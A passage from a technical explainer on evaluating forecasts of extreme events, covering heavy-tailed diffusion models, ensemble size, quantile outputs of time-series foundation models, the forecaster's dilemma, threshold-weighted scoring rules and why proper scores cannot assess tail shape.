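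In *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) dispute that heavier-tailed noise is generally better. They derived error bounds for a standard diffusion model and for one with heavy-tailed stable noise. Generation starts from pure noise, so any difference between the fully noised data and pure noise introduces an error. Running the noising process for longer shrinks this error much faster in the heavy-tailed model, but that model's training error grows in proportion to the number of steps. With limited data, the growth in training error can outweigh the benefit. The bounds rest on different assumptions for the two models, so they show how heavy-tailed noise could hurt but don't prove that it does.

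Their experiments included a control that set the network's parameters to zero but kept the rest of the sampling procedure. On simulated heavy-tailed data with 150 dimensions, the Student t model's tail barely differed from the control's, so most of it came from the chosen noise rather than the data. A model can therefore score well on the tail because its noise happened to suit the data. On wildfire sizes, which are one-dimensional, both heavy-tailed models clearly beat their controls and recovered a meaningful tail. Models with normal noise were competitive with the heavy-tailed ones at least up to the 0.99 quantile, and on the simulated data they did better at the 0.9999 quantile.

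Cherkaoui and colleagues used small networks, about 20,000 to 25,000 training samples, and one final training run per model, so their results don't rule out the gains that Pandey and colleagues found. Together, the two studies suggest testing the choice of noise distribution on held-out extremes.

### How many members does an ensemble need?

Even a generative model with exactly the right distribution gives poor estimates of rare probabilities if it produces too few samples. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in 1,000 and the forecaster uses the share of ensemble members in which it happens. The forecasts are correct on average, but with 50 members, each has a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of being zero. Otherwise it is at least 2%, which is 20 times the true probability.

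| Members | Expected number with the event | Chance that none has it | Standard error relative to true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 95% | 447% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 7,424 | 7.4 | 0.06% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 100 | Negligible | 10% |

AI weather models need so little computation that large ensembles are practical. Ankur Mahesh and colleagues ran 7,424 members for each day of summer 2023, the ensemble size in the third row. They reported that fewer outcomes fell outside this ensemble's range than outside the range of smaller ones.

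A larger ensemble reduces sampling error but can't correct a biased model. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* with PlaSim, a simplified climate model fast enough to simulate a reference ensemble of 50,000 summers. They trained an AI model on 100 years of PlaSim data and also used it to simulate 50,000 summers. The AI model's return periods for week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest were wrong even at the scale of decades.

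The same AI model was much more useful as a guide for the physical model, PlaSim. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and paused them at set times. The AI model forecast how hot each would become, and an algorithm duplicated the promising simulations and stopped some of the others. The algorithm also weighted each simulation to keep the probabilities correct. For example, if it split one into two copies, each copy counted half as much.

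This method estimated return periods accurately up to 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about 50 years. Estimates from an older version, which favoured simulations that were already hot, levelled off after about 100 years, wrongly implying that heat waves had an upper limit. GPD fits to 400 ordinary simulations gave ranges that contained the true values but were up to four times as wide as the new method's at return periods of around 10,000 years.

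For a 10,000-year heat wave, the method was generally over 100 times more efficient than ordinary simulation. The exception was the variance of the probability estimates for France, where the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. All these results are for the climate simulated by PlaSim, and the return periods of real heat waves may differ.

### Which quantiles do foundation models output?

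*Time-series foundation models* are large networks trained on many different series so they can forecast a new one, such as a town's electricity demand, without further training. The table compares some of the main ones.

| Models | Output | Highest quantile level available |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM-3 | Nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chronos-2 | A fixed set of quantiles | 0.99 |
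| Chronos-T5, Moirai 1.1, Sundial | Random samples, usually 100 in tests | About 0.99 with 100 samples |
| Aurora-X | A quantile at any requested level | Any level below 1 |

Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, predicts the same nine quantile levels as many older models. One outcome in ten should exceed the highest of them, although Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, describe them as "a full probabilistic view of the forecast uncertainty". Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, could therefore test no interval wider than 80%. TimesFM-3's predecessor, TimesFM-2.5, had an optional continuous quantile output, according to *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026). Moirai also lost information about the tail when version 2.0 replaced a mixture of distributions with quantiles, a change that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes.

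Chronos-2 predicts quantiles further into the tail. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's 90%, 95% and 98% intervals with those of other models that predict extreme quantiles, and Chronos-2 had the best result in 23 of 24 comparisons. But the grid operator in the earlier example needs the 0.995 quantile, which is beyond the model's range.

*Aurora-X* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes the quantile level as an input, so users can request a 0.9999 quantile, but the answer isn't necessarily reliable. Training used the pinball loss at levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one draw in a thousand was above 0.999. The model's output also changes continuously with the level and stays finite as the level approaches 1, so every forecast has a maximum, even if the true distribution has none.

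### What the benchmarks leave untested

*GIFT-Eval* (2024), a widely used benchmark for these models, reports a CRPS. In tests by Jain and Sen, TimesFM-3 ranked first on this benchmark among pre-trained models for probabilistic forecasts, although it outputs no quantile above 0.9. The benchmark in *It's TIME* (2026) uses nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, for models that output quantiles. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* uses the same nine because they are the only levels that all 14 of its models support. Some older competitions scored quantiles further into the tails. The energy forecasting competition GEFCom2014 scored 99 quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99, and the M5 Uncertainty Competition scored nine from 0.005 to 0.995.

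A score based on quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't change if a forecast's 0.999 quantile moves from 51 GW to 510 GW. A model without any quantile above 0.9 can lead GIFT-Eval, so the new best result that *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports there is weak evidence about the tail of its forecasts.

The nine quantiles also do little to constrain the rest of the distribution. For example, the normal forecast for tomorrow's peak demand has a mean of 45 GW and a standard deviation of 2 GW. A Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same mean and 0.9 quantile matches all nine quantiles to within 0.11 GW, or about 0.25% of demand. Yet the chance of exceeding the 50 GW capacity is 0.62% under the normal distribution and 2.0% under the Student t, and the 0.999 quantiles are 51.2 and 57.0 GW. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) warns that extrapolating from these levels to the 0.99 quantile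 is unreliable without retraining.

Users can add a tail model themselves. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) uses the forecast 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles as thresholds and fits a GPD beyond each. A foundation model's 0.9 quantile could also serve as a threshold, and it is close to the thresholds that worked best in Belzile and Davison's simulations. Three years of daily data would provide about 110 excesses over it, which is enough to estimate a single tail roughly but probably too few to learn how the tail's shape changes with the weather.

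## Why is it misleading to judge forecasts only on the disasters that happened?

People tend to ask how good a forecast was only after something has gone wrong. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the Supreme Court cleared them only in 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain that if forecasts are judged only on the disasters that happened, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster.

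### An alarmist's record

Suppose 100 of 1,000 winter evenings are cold enough to give a 10% chance of an electricity shortage, and the other 900 carry no risk. A calibrated forecaster says 10% on the cold evenings and 0% on the others, while an alarmist says 100% every evening. Ten shortages occur, all on cold evenings. As in the earlier cost-loss example, the grid operator can avert a loss of 200 by paying 1 for protection.

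| Forecaster | Brier score on the ten shortages | Brier score on all evenings | Operator's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.81 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 0.99 | 1,000 |

The alarmist has a perfect record on the shortages, but following the alarmist's advice costs ten times as much.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal with full predictive distributions. They simulated each outcome as the sum of a forecastable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3, both normal. The "perfect" forecaster knew the forecastable part, the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the average CRPS was 0.46 for the perfect forecaster, 0.57 for the unconditional one and 2.05 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist came first, with 0.79 to the perfect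 forecaster's 0.96. The log score gave the same two rankings.

The cause is the shrinkage described earlier for squared error. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean is on average only 0.67, while the extremist's is 3.17, which is slightly closer. If noise made up a small enough share of the variance, the perfect forecaster would score better on the extremes too. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

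### What a weight on the outcome rewards

Dropping the ordinary days is equivalent to multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. Let g be the true density and S any proper score. The expected weighted score of a forecast F is

∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy = c ∫ g_w(y) S(F, y) dy, where g_w(y) = w(y)g(y)/c and c = ∫ w(y)g(y) dy.

The right-hand side is a constant times the expected score if outcomes followed g_w instead of g. Since S is proper, the best report is g_w. The weighted score is therefore improper unless the weight is constant.

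Tomorrow's demand forecast has a mean of 45 GW, a standard deviation of 2 GW and a 0.62% chance of exceeding 50 GW. If forecasts are scored only on evenings when demand exceeds 50 GW, the best report is the distribution of demand on those evenings, so the forecaster should state a 100% chance of a shortage. Under squared error, the best single number would be 50.65 GW, the average demand on those evenings. The report is still distorted if all evenings count but those above 50 GW count 100 times as much as the others. The best report then gives a 38% chance of exceeding 50 GW.

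Choosing cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem when checking a single forecaster's calibration, but it can still fail when comparing forecasters. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) illustrates this with two rainfall forecasting systems. An agency compares their squared errors on hours of heavy rain (at least 20 millimetres), and system B sees system A's forecast before issuing its own.

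- If the agency selects hours when heavy rain fell, B should always forecast the average rainfall given that it is heavy.
- If it selects hours when either system forecast heavy rain, B can raise a forecast to 20 whenever it expects 20 to beat A's number, which brings a favourable hour into the comparison.
- If it also includes hours when heavy rain fell unforecast, B can use the same trick, and otherwise forecast 19.9 in case heavy rain brings the hour in anyway.
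- If it selects hours when A forecast heavy rain, B can do nothing, but A's developers can avoid the comparison altogether by never forecasting more than 19.9.

### Scores that emphasise the tail and stay proper

The usual repair is to put the weight on the threshold z inside the CRPS, where it does not depend on what happened. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan (2011) popularised this *threshold-weighted CRPS*:

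twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

For each z, the squared term is a Brier score, and forecasters minimise its expected value by reporting the probability they believe. Adding up these scores with fixed, non-negative weights preserves that property. The most common weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, so the integral starts at t. Raising every value below t to t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS gives the same result. The score includes every case, and on quiet evenings it penalises any probability the forecast placed above t.

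Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk (2011) adapted the log score in a similar way. Their *censored likelihood* score is

−ln f(y) if y > t, and −ln F(t) if y ≤ t.

Above the threshold it is the ordinary log score. Below it, only the forecast probability of staying below matters.

Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, give a general recipe that repairs the improper score more directly. If the evaluation keeps only exceedances, it should compare them with the forecast's own distribution given an exceedance, F_t. An honest forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate, because the conversion from F to F_t already accounts for the selection. But this score cannot distinguish a forecast that gives exceedances a 0.1% chance from one that gives them 10%, if both agree about the sizes. The recipe therefore adds a proper score s for the exceedance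 probability p = 1 − F(t):

1{y > t} S(F_t, y) + s(p, 1{y > t}).

Using log scores for both parts gives the censored likelihood. Using the CRPS for the size and the Brier score for the probability is also proper, but their relative weight depends on the units. Measuring demand in megawatts instead of gigawatts would multiply the CRPS by 1,000 and leave the Brier score unchanged.

The threshold-weighted CRPS does not fit this recipe. Allen, Bhend and colleagues, in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out a practical difference. When demand stays below 50 GW, the recipe gives the same score to two forecasts that each gave a 5% chance of exceeding that level, even if one predicted 51 GW in that event and the other 60 GW. The threshold-weighted CRPS penalises the second forecast more. It also changes smoothly as the outcome crosses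 the threshold, whereas the alternatives can jump.

For forecasts that consist of a single number x, Taggart splits the squared error into a part for values below t and a part for values above it. Writing (a)₊ for the larger of a and 0, the upper part is

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊.

When x and y are both above t this is the ordinary squared error, and when both are below it is zero.

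The table applies three of these scores with a threshold of 50 GW. Both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2 GW. The alarming forecast has a mean of 52 GW and the quiet one has a mean of 48 GW. Taggart's score uses only the means.

| Case | Forecast mean | Outcome | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood | Taggart's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 52 | 52 | 0.45 | 1.61 | 0 |
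| Miss | 48 | 52 | 1.72 | 3.61 | 4 |
| False alarm | 52 | 48 | 1.19 | 1.84 | 12 |
| Correct all-clear | 48 | 48 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0 |

For the hit, the threshold-weighted CRPS integrates F² from 50 to 52 GW, which gives 0.22, and (1 − F)² from 52 GW upwards, which gives 0.23. The ordinary CRPS is 2.91 for both the miss and the false alarm. The weighted version retains more of that score for the miss than for the false alarm, because the forecast that missed was most wrong at thresholds above 50 GW.

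Taggart's score, by contrast, penalises the false alarm three times as much as the miss. The ratio is the same whenever the forecast and outcome are an equal distance d from the threshold on opposite sides, since the formula gives d² for a miss and −d² + 4d² = 3d² for a false alarm. Taggart interprets the score as the regret of users who act whenever the forecast exceeds their own decision level, summed over all levels above t. Under squared error, a user's regret is proportional to the distance between that level and the outcome. In both cases, the users with levels between 50 and 52 GW made the wrong choice. Demand was 2 to 4 GW below their levels after the false alarm, but at most 2 GW above them after the miss.

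Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that this ratio may not suit users for whom a miss is the worse error, and that it can change the ranking of weather models. Also, when the true mean is below the threshold, all forecasts below the threshold have the same expected score. If tomorrow's demand has a mean of 45 GW, for example, forecasts of 40 and 49.9 GW have the same expected score. However the score is weighted, a single-number forecast of the mean cannot express a small risk of a shortage.

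Proper weighting restored the correct order in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With a threshold at the 0.95 quantile, the threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The extremist scored far worse than the other two, but the gap between the two calibrated forecasters was small.

An evaluator also has to choose the weight. A weight of zero below t ignores all errors there, so Lerch and colleagues suggest one that rises gradually around the threshold. Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed weighting quantile levels, for example by counting only the forecast's quantiles above the 0.95 level. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) argues that this is less useful, because it emphasises part of the forecast rather than particular outcomes. On a mild evening, those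 quantiles might all lie around 43 GW, which poses no risk.

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes the threshold-weighted CRPS as the most widely used threshold-weighted score. The paper mentions a case in which human meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error. Modellers can also train on weighted scores, as Wessel and colleagues do.

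### Does weighting help to find the better forecast?

Lerch and colleagues tested the scores on forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the best of four models was an autoregression whose parameters and volatility could change over time (an autoregression predicts a series from its own past values). Its CRPS for current-quarter inflation was 0.143, compared with 0.167 for a version with constant parameters.

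They then kept only the most extreme tenth of quarters, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. The constant version now beat the flexible one for both variables. All four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. The threshold-weighted CRPS mostly restored the original order. For current-quarter inflation, the flexible model scored 0.018 and the constant one 0.026, where lower is better. But the evidence that the models differed was generally weaker than under the unweighted CRPS.

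That raised the question of whether weighting adds *statistical power*, the chance that a test detects a real difference. The usual test, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. When one of the forecasts is the true distribution, there is a theoretical reason to prefer the unweighted log score. The difference between two log scores, summed over all cases, is the log-likelihood ratio, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions. In simulations that compared a true normal distribution with a Student t, the unweighted log score had much more power than the weighted scores when the threshold was far out in the tail.

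Lerch and colleagues then designed a comparison that should have favoured weighting. One forecast was a wrong distribution and the other was an equal mixture of that distribution and the true one, so the mixture was better under every proper score. The forecasts differed only above zero, and each test used 100 outcomes. When the truth was normal and the wrong distribution had a heavy upper tail, tests using the threshold-weighted CRPS and censored likelihood detected the better forecast more often as the threshold rose. When the truth had the heavy tail and the wrong distribution was normal, the tests' power fell to zero as the threshold rose, and they increasingly rated the worse forecast as better.

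This happens because samples are small. If the true chance of exceeding the threshold is 0.1%, about 90% of samples of 100 contain no exceedance. In those samples, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecast placed above the threshold, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. The rare samples that do contain an exceedance offset this advantage on average, but an evaluator usually has only one sample. The same bias may also account for the apparent success in the first case, where the better forecast had the lighter tail.

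Holzmann and Klar reply that these experiments missed the purpose of weighting, which is to ignore errors outside the region of interest. In one of their simulations, the true distribution was normal, and two forecasts each had one correct half and one half with too heavy a tail. The forecasts were equally good overall, so unweighted scores favoured the one with the correct upper half only about as often as expected by chance. Scores weighted towards the upper half favoured it much more often.

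They also prove that, in a simplified setting with independent outcomes and a one-sided test, no other score based only on the region of interest gives a more powerful test than censored likelihood. No valid test of any kind has a higher minimum power in this setting.

They also forecast Deutsche Bank's daily share returns with two volatility models, one with a symmetric Student t distribution and one with a skewed version. Over 1,525 days, the models' log scores did not differ significantly (the test statistic was −0.39, and values beyond about ±2 are significant). Under censored likelihood, the skewed model scored significantly better for losses of more than 1% (2.38), while the symmetric model scored better for gains, though not quite significantly (−1.93). A risk manager who cares only about losses would therefore choose the skewed model, for a reason the unweighted log score does not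 show.

Unweighted log scores are better for deciding which of two distributions is true, but in practice usually neither is true, and a user who cares about one region needs a weighted score. Holzmann and Klar's evidence does not rule out the small-sample bias, because their simulated outcomes were all normal, so the forecast with the more accurate upper tail was again the one with the lighter tail. In the Deutsche Bank data, losses of more than 1% occurred on 30% of the days, too often to count as extreme. An evaluator should probably set the threshold low enough that dozens of outcomes in the test data exceed it.

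De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that censoring a forecast keeps more information than conditioning on an exceedance. They apply ordinary strictly proper scores to the censored forecast. The final version appeared in 2026, and the Amsterdam School of Economics' *Study by ASE researchers accepted in leading journal* (2026) reports that the method gives the most powerful test for certain hypotheses and had higher power in applications to finance, inflation and climate.

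### Pooling sites of different sizes

Evaluators often average scores over many places to collect more extremes. The CRPS and its threshold-weighted version are in the units of the outcome, so places where the outcome varies more count for more in the average. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, simulated two sites whose extremes had the same shape but scales of 1.5 and 3, with each threshold at the site's own 0.9 quantile. The penalty for overestimating the scale by 20% is exactly twice as large at the second site, so a forecaster who wants a low average penalty has more reason to get the second site right than the first. Differences this large occur in real data. The fitted scale of annual maximum water levels is 0.175 metres on Lake Superior and 0.395 metres on Lakes Michigan and Huron.

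Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A national grid operator may rightly care more about a 1 GW error than a 0.1 GW error, wherever it occurs. But towns build their drains for local conditions, so the same proportional error in extreme rainfall may do as much harm in a dry town as in a wet one. For such cases, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues propose a scaled score:

E|v(X) − v(y)| / E|v(X) − v(X′)| + ½ ln E|v(X) − v(X′)|.

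Here v(x) is the larger of x and t, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The denominator measures the forecast's own spread above the threshold, so the units cancel. The score is proper. It penalizes small proportional errors in the distribution of exceedances about equally at every scale, as does censored likelihood.

However, the scaled score can penalize a forecast very heavily. Suppose a forecast gives a small probability p of exceeding the threshold, and the outcome then exceeds it by the average excess the forecast implied. The first term of the score is about 1/(2p), or 500 when p is 0.1%. One such event could decide a comparison over hundreds of sites.

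### Yes-or-no forecasts of rare events

Many warnings are simply yes or no, and meteorologists have argued about how to score them since the 1880s. In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were correct 96.6% of the time. Never forecasting a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, recount how Grove Karl Gilbert responded that year with a measure that ignores correct all-clears:

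hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

Meteorologists later reinvented it twice, as the threat score and the critical success index. It gives zero to someone who never forecasts a tornado. But as events get rarer, forecasters usually detect a smaller share of them, so the threat score tends to zero for almost any real forecasting system. The share of correct forecasts tends to one, even for random guesses, so neither measure helps to distinguish a good system from a bad one when events are very rare.

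Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how quickly performance declines as events get rarer. If p is the frequency of the event and H is the *hit rate*, the share of events that the system forecast, their *extreme dependency score* is

EDS = (ln p − ln H)/(ln p + ln H).

The score settled near two-thirds for heavy rain in 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, which were adjusted so that the system forecast each event as often as it occurred. At that value, halving the frequency of the event divides the number of hits by about 2.3, compared with four for random forecasts.

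The EDS is also subject to the forecaster's dilemma. Its formula omits false alarms, so a forecaster who predicts the event every time has a hit rate of 1 and a perfect score of 1. The EDS also changes with the frequency of the event, even if the system's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) describes a system that forecasts 55% of events and gives false alarms on 5% of occasions without one. Its EDS is 0.59 in a period when the event occurs 10% of the time and 0.34 when it occurs 30% of the time.

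Their *extremal dependence index* replaces the event's frequency with the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-events for which the system forecast an event:

EDI = (ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H).

For the same system, the EDI is 0.67 in both periods. Random forecasts have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so they score zero however often they raise the alarm. A symmetric version, SEDI, also includes the logarithms of 1 − F and 1 − H:

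SEDI = (ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H))/(ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)).

It gives 0.71 here. Both indices are harder to manipulate than the EDS, though not impossible.

To give a yes-or-no forecast, the forecaster also has to choose a probability threshold for saying yes, and any one threshold suits only some users. With a 50% threshold, a 0.62% and a 40% chance of a shortage both become "no", although the grid operator should buy protection in both cases. According to slides published by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, probability forecasts also let decision-makers quantify their own risk and are harder to hedge (misstate to get a better score).

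## Can any score tell a right tail from a wrong one?

Weighting a score towards high thresholds makes tail errors count for more, but the score still cannot identify the shape parameter ξ, which describes how exceedance probabilities fall far beyond the data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast with the wrong shape can come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score, whichever proper score is used. High quantiles, and the average loss beyond them, can still be scored, so the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

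### What a score can identify

A property of a distribution is *elicitable* if some score has its lowest expected value exactly when the forecaster reports the property's true value. Squared error elicits the mean, and the pinball loss elicits a quantile if that quantile is unique.

The variance is not elicitable. Suppose one quantity is always 0 and another is always 10. Both have a variance of 0, so a score that elicited the variance would favour a report of 0 in either case. Now let a fair coin toss decide between them. The expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores in the two cases, so 0 would still be the best report, but the variance is now 25. The variance can instead be calculated from the mean and the mean square, which are both elicitable.

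The shape parameter passes this test, since mixing two heavy-tailed distributions with the same shape leaves the shape unchanged. Brehmer and Strokorb therefore needed another argument. When two heavy-tailed distributions have different shapes, their mixture has the larger shape, however small the weight of that distribution in the mixture. They call a property that behaves this way a *max-functional*.

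Suppose F₀ has a shape of 0.1, F₁ has a shape of 0.3, and some score elicits the shape. Let D(λ) be the expected score for reporting 0.1 minus the expected score for reporting 0.3, when a share λ of outcomes comes from F₁ and the rest from F₀. Expected scores average over the two sources, so

D(λ) = (1 − λ)D(0) + λD(1).

D(0) is negative, because 0.1 is the right report for F₀, and D(1) is positive. At some λ between 0 and 1, D(λ) is zero and the two reports tie. But every mixture with λ above zero has a shape of 0.3, so 0.3 should score strictly better there, and this contradiction means that no such score can exist.

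The same proof applies to the highest value a distribution can produce. Asking for more information solved the problem for the variance, but it doesn't here. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of elicitable properties determines a max-functional if those properties change continuously with λ. Means and quantiles usually do change continuously, but the shape jumps from 0.1 to 0.3 as soon as λ is above zero.

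### A wrong tail at almost no cost

A forecaster who reports a full distribution also reports its shape, so a proper score might seem to solve the problem. But let G be the true distribution, let H have a heavier tail, and let the forecast be F = (1 − ε)G + εH. F and G differ by ε(H − G), so by the formula given earlier, the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by only

ε² ∫ (H(z) − G(z))² dz.

The river exceeds 500 cubic metres a second in three floods a year, and the excesses are exponential with a scale of 100. If H is a GPD with the same scale and a shape of 0.5, and ε is 0.001, the integral is 5.7 and the excess CRPS is 0.0000057 cubic metres a second. The correct forecast's expected CRPS is 50, about nine million times as much. It would take about 37 million independent floods for the average difference between the two forecasts' scores to reach twice its standard error.

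| Level (m³/s) | True return period | Return period under the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,070 | 100 years | 98 years |
| 1,500 | 7,300 years | 4,600 years |
| 2,000 | 1.1 million years | 24,000 years |
| 2,500 | 160 million years | 40,000 years |

The forecast is almost right about the 100-year flood but very wrong about the largest floods. If F were the truth and the forecaster reported G, the excess CRPS would be just as small, but the error would be more dangerous because a flood of 2,000 would occur about 46 times as often as forecast.

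The log score is more sensitive to the tail, but it has the same limitation. The density of F is at least 0.999 times the density of G everywhere, so when G is true, F's penalty is never more than −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, above G's. This holds for any H, even one with an infinite mean.

For proper scores in general, let d(F, G) be the expected excess penalty for forecasting F when G is true. If outcomes followed F, reporting F could not score worse on average than reporting G. A share 1 − ε of those outcomes would come from G, where reporting F costs an extra d(F, G). The remaining share ε would come from H, where reporting F instead of G can save at most d(G, H). Hence

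(1 − ε) d(F, G) ≤ ε d(G, H).

If d(G, H) is finite, F's excess penalty shrinks to zero with ε, but its shape remains that of H.

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already found this problem in the CRPS and its weighted versions. They kept the forecast correct up to a high threshold u and changed only the distribution of the excesses over u. If p is the probability of exceeding u, the forecast's expected CRPS is higher than that of the true distribution by p² times the integrated squared difference between the true and forecast excess distributions. For the 50 GW threshold in the demand example, p² is about 0.00004. Starting the integral at a fixed threshold doesn't help, because the forecast may be wrong only above a much higher one.

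### More scores, or more than the average

A forecast that does well under one score may do badly under another, so an evaluator could require it to do well under a whole family of scores. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen and colleagues prove that this is "all or nothing". Suppose that for every forecast with a heavier tail than G, at least one score in the family gives an excess penalty of at least some fixed amount c when G is true. Rearranging the inequality above shows that the score that catches F must have

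d(G, H) ≥ c(1 − ε)/ε.

That is 999c when ε is 0.001, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. The family's largest penalty for forecasting G is therefore infinite when any heavier-tailed H is true. A forecast with a slightly light tail and one with a far lighter tail could both get an infinite penalty, so the family could not rank them. Allen and colleagues propose checking tail calibration instead.

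Taillardat and colleagues suggest studying the whole distribution of a forecaster's scores instead of the average. They simulated a million outcomes from the earlier example with a varying exponential rate, where the long-run distribution has a shape of 0.25. The ideal forecaster knew each rate. A forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution had an average CRPS 14% higher than the ideal forecaster's, and an "extremist" who knew each rate but inflated the scale by 80% had an average 23% higher.

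They treat this ranking as a flaw in the CRPS, because the extremist has the correct shape parameter, zero, and the long-run forecaster does not. This criticism is not very convincing, because the extremist gives an exceedance probability of 2.2% where the true one is 0.1%, an error that would matter to most users. A correct shape parameter is weak evidence that the probabilities at a given threshold are right.

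Their alternative, an index, relies on the fact that once the outcome is far above the forecast, each further unit adds about one unit to the CRPS. On extreme days, the long-run forecaster's scores therefore have a tail with the same shape as that of the outcomes. A forecaster with useful information about those days should have a different distribution of scores, and the index measures the difference. In the simulation, the index ranked the calibrated forecasters correctly, but it rated the extremists above the ideal forecaster. Because it uses only the days with large outcomes, it is subject to the forecaster's dilemma unless the forecasts are already calibrated. Even for calibrated forecasts, Taillardat and colleagues only conjecture that the index ranks them correctly, with support from simulation.

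### Expected shortfall

Any fixed quantile is elicitable, including the 0.999 quantile, although estimating one that high may take more data than is available. Waghmare and Ziegel's summary of the theorem, that proper scoring rules "cannot assess tail properties of distributions", is therefore too broad if tail properties include high quantiles.

*Expected shortfall*, a common measure of financial risk, is the average outcome beyond a quantile. In the demand example, the 0.99 quantile is 49.65 GW, and demand on the evenings above it averages 50.33 GW. Expected shortfall isn't elicitable by itself, for the same reason as the variance: mixing two distributions that share a value can change it. Suppose loss A is always 2, while loss B is 3 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise. The worst half of outcomes averages 2 for each loss, but 2.25 for an equal mixture of A and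 B.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that expected shortfall is elicitable jointly with its quantile. A short companion paper by Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, gives scores for the pair. Rewritten for the upper tail, with q as the reported quantile at level τ and s as the reported shortfall, one of them is

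pinball loss of q + exp(−s) × (Z − s − 1), where Z = q + (y − q)₊/(1 − τ).

The average of Z is smallest when q is the true quantile, and that smallest value is the expected shortfall. For any given q, the second term has its lowest expected value when s equals the average of Z. That lowest value is −exp(−s), which is smaller still when the average of Z is smaller, so the forecaster also has a reason to report the right quantile. (Demand should be measured from a base such as 50 GW, or exp(−s) will be too tiny to matter.)

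Fissler and colleagues tested a similar score on simulated financial returns. They compared two models' forecasts of the 0.025 quantile and of the average return below it, using 250 days at a time. One model used each day's expected return, and the other used only the long-run distribution. A test at the 5% level found the first model better in 87% of 10,000 repetitions. Traditional tests, which check only whether a model's own estimates are correct, tended to accept both models. The joint score was therefore useful with only about six days in the tail, although the models differed in their daily means, which is much easier to detect than a difference in tail shape.

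### Recovering the shape with stronger assumptions

Scores share this difficulty with every other method, because none can detect H from a record that contains no outcomes from it. In the earlier example, the snowmelt floods likewise contained no evidence of hurricanes. Estimating a tail's shape always requires assuming that the tail is already regular within the range of the data.

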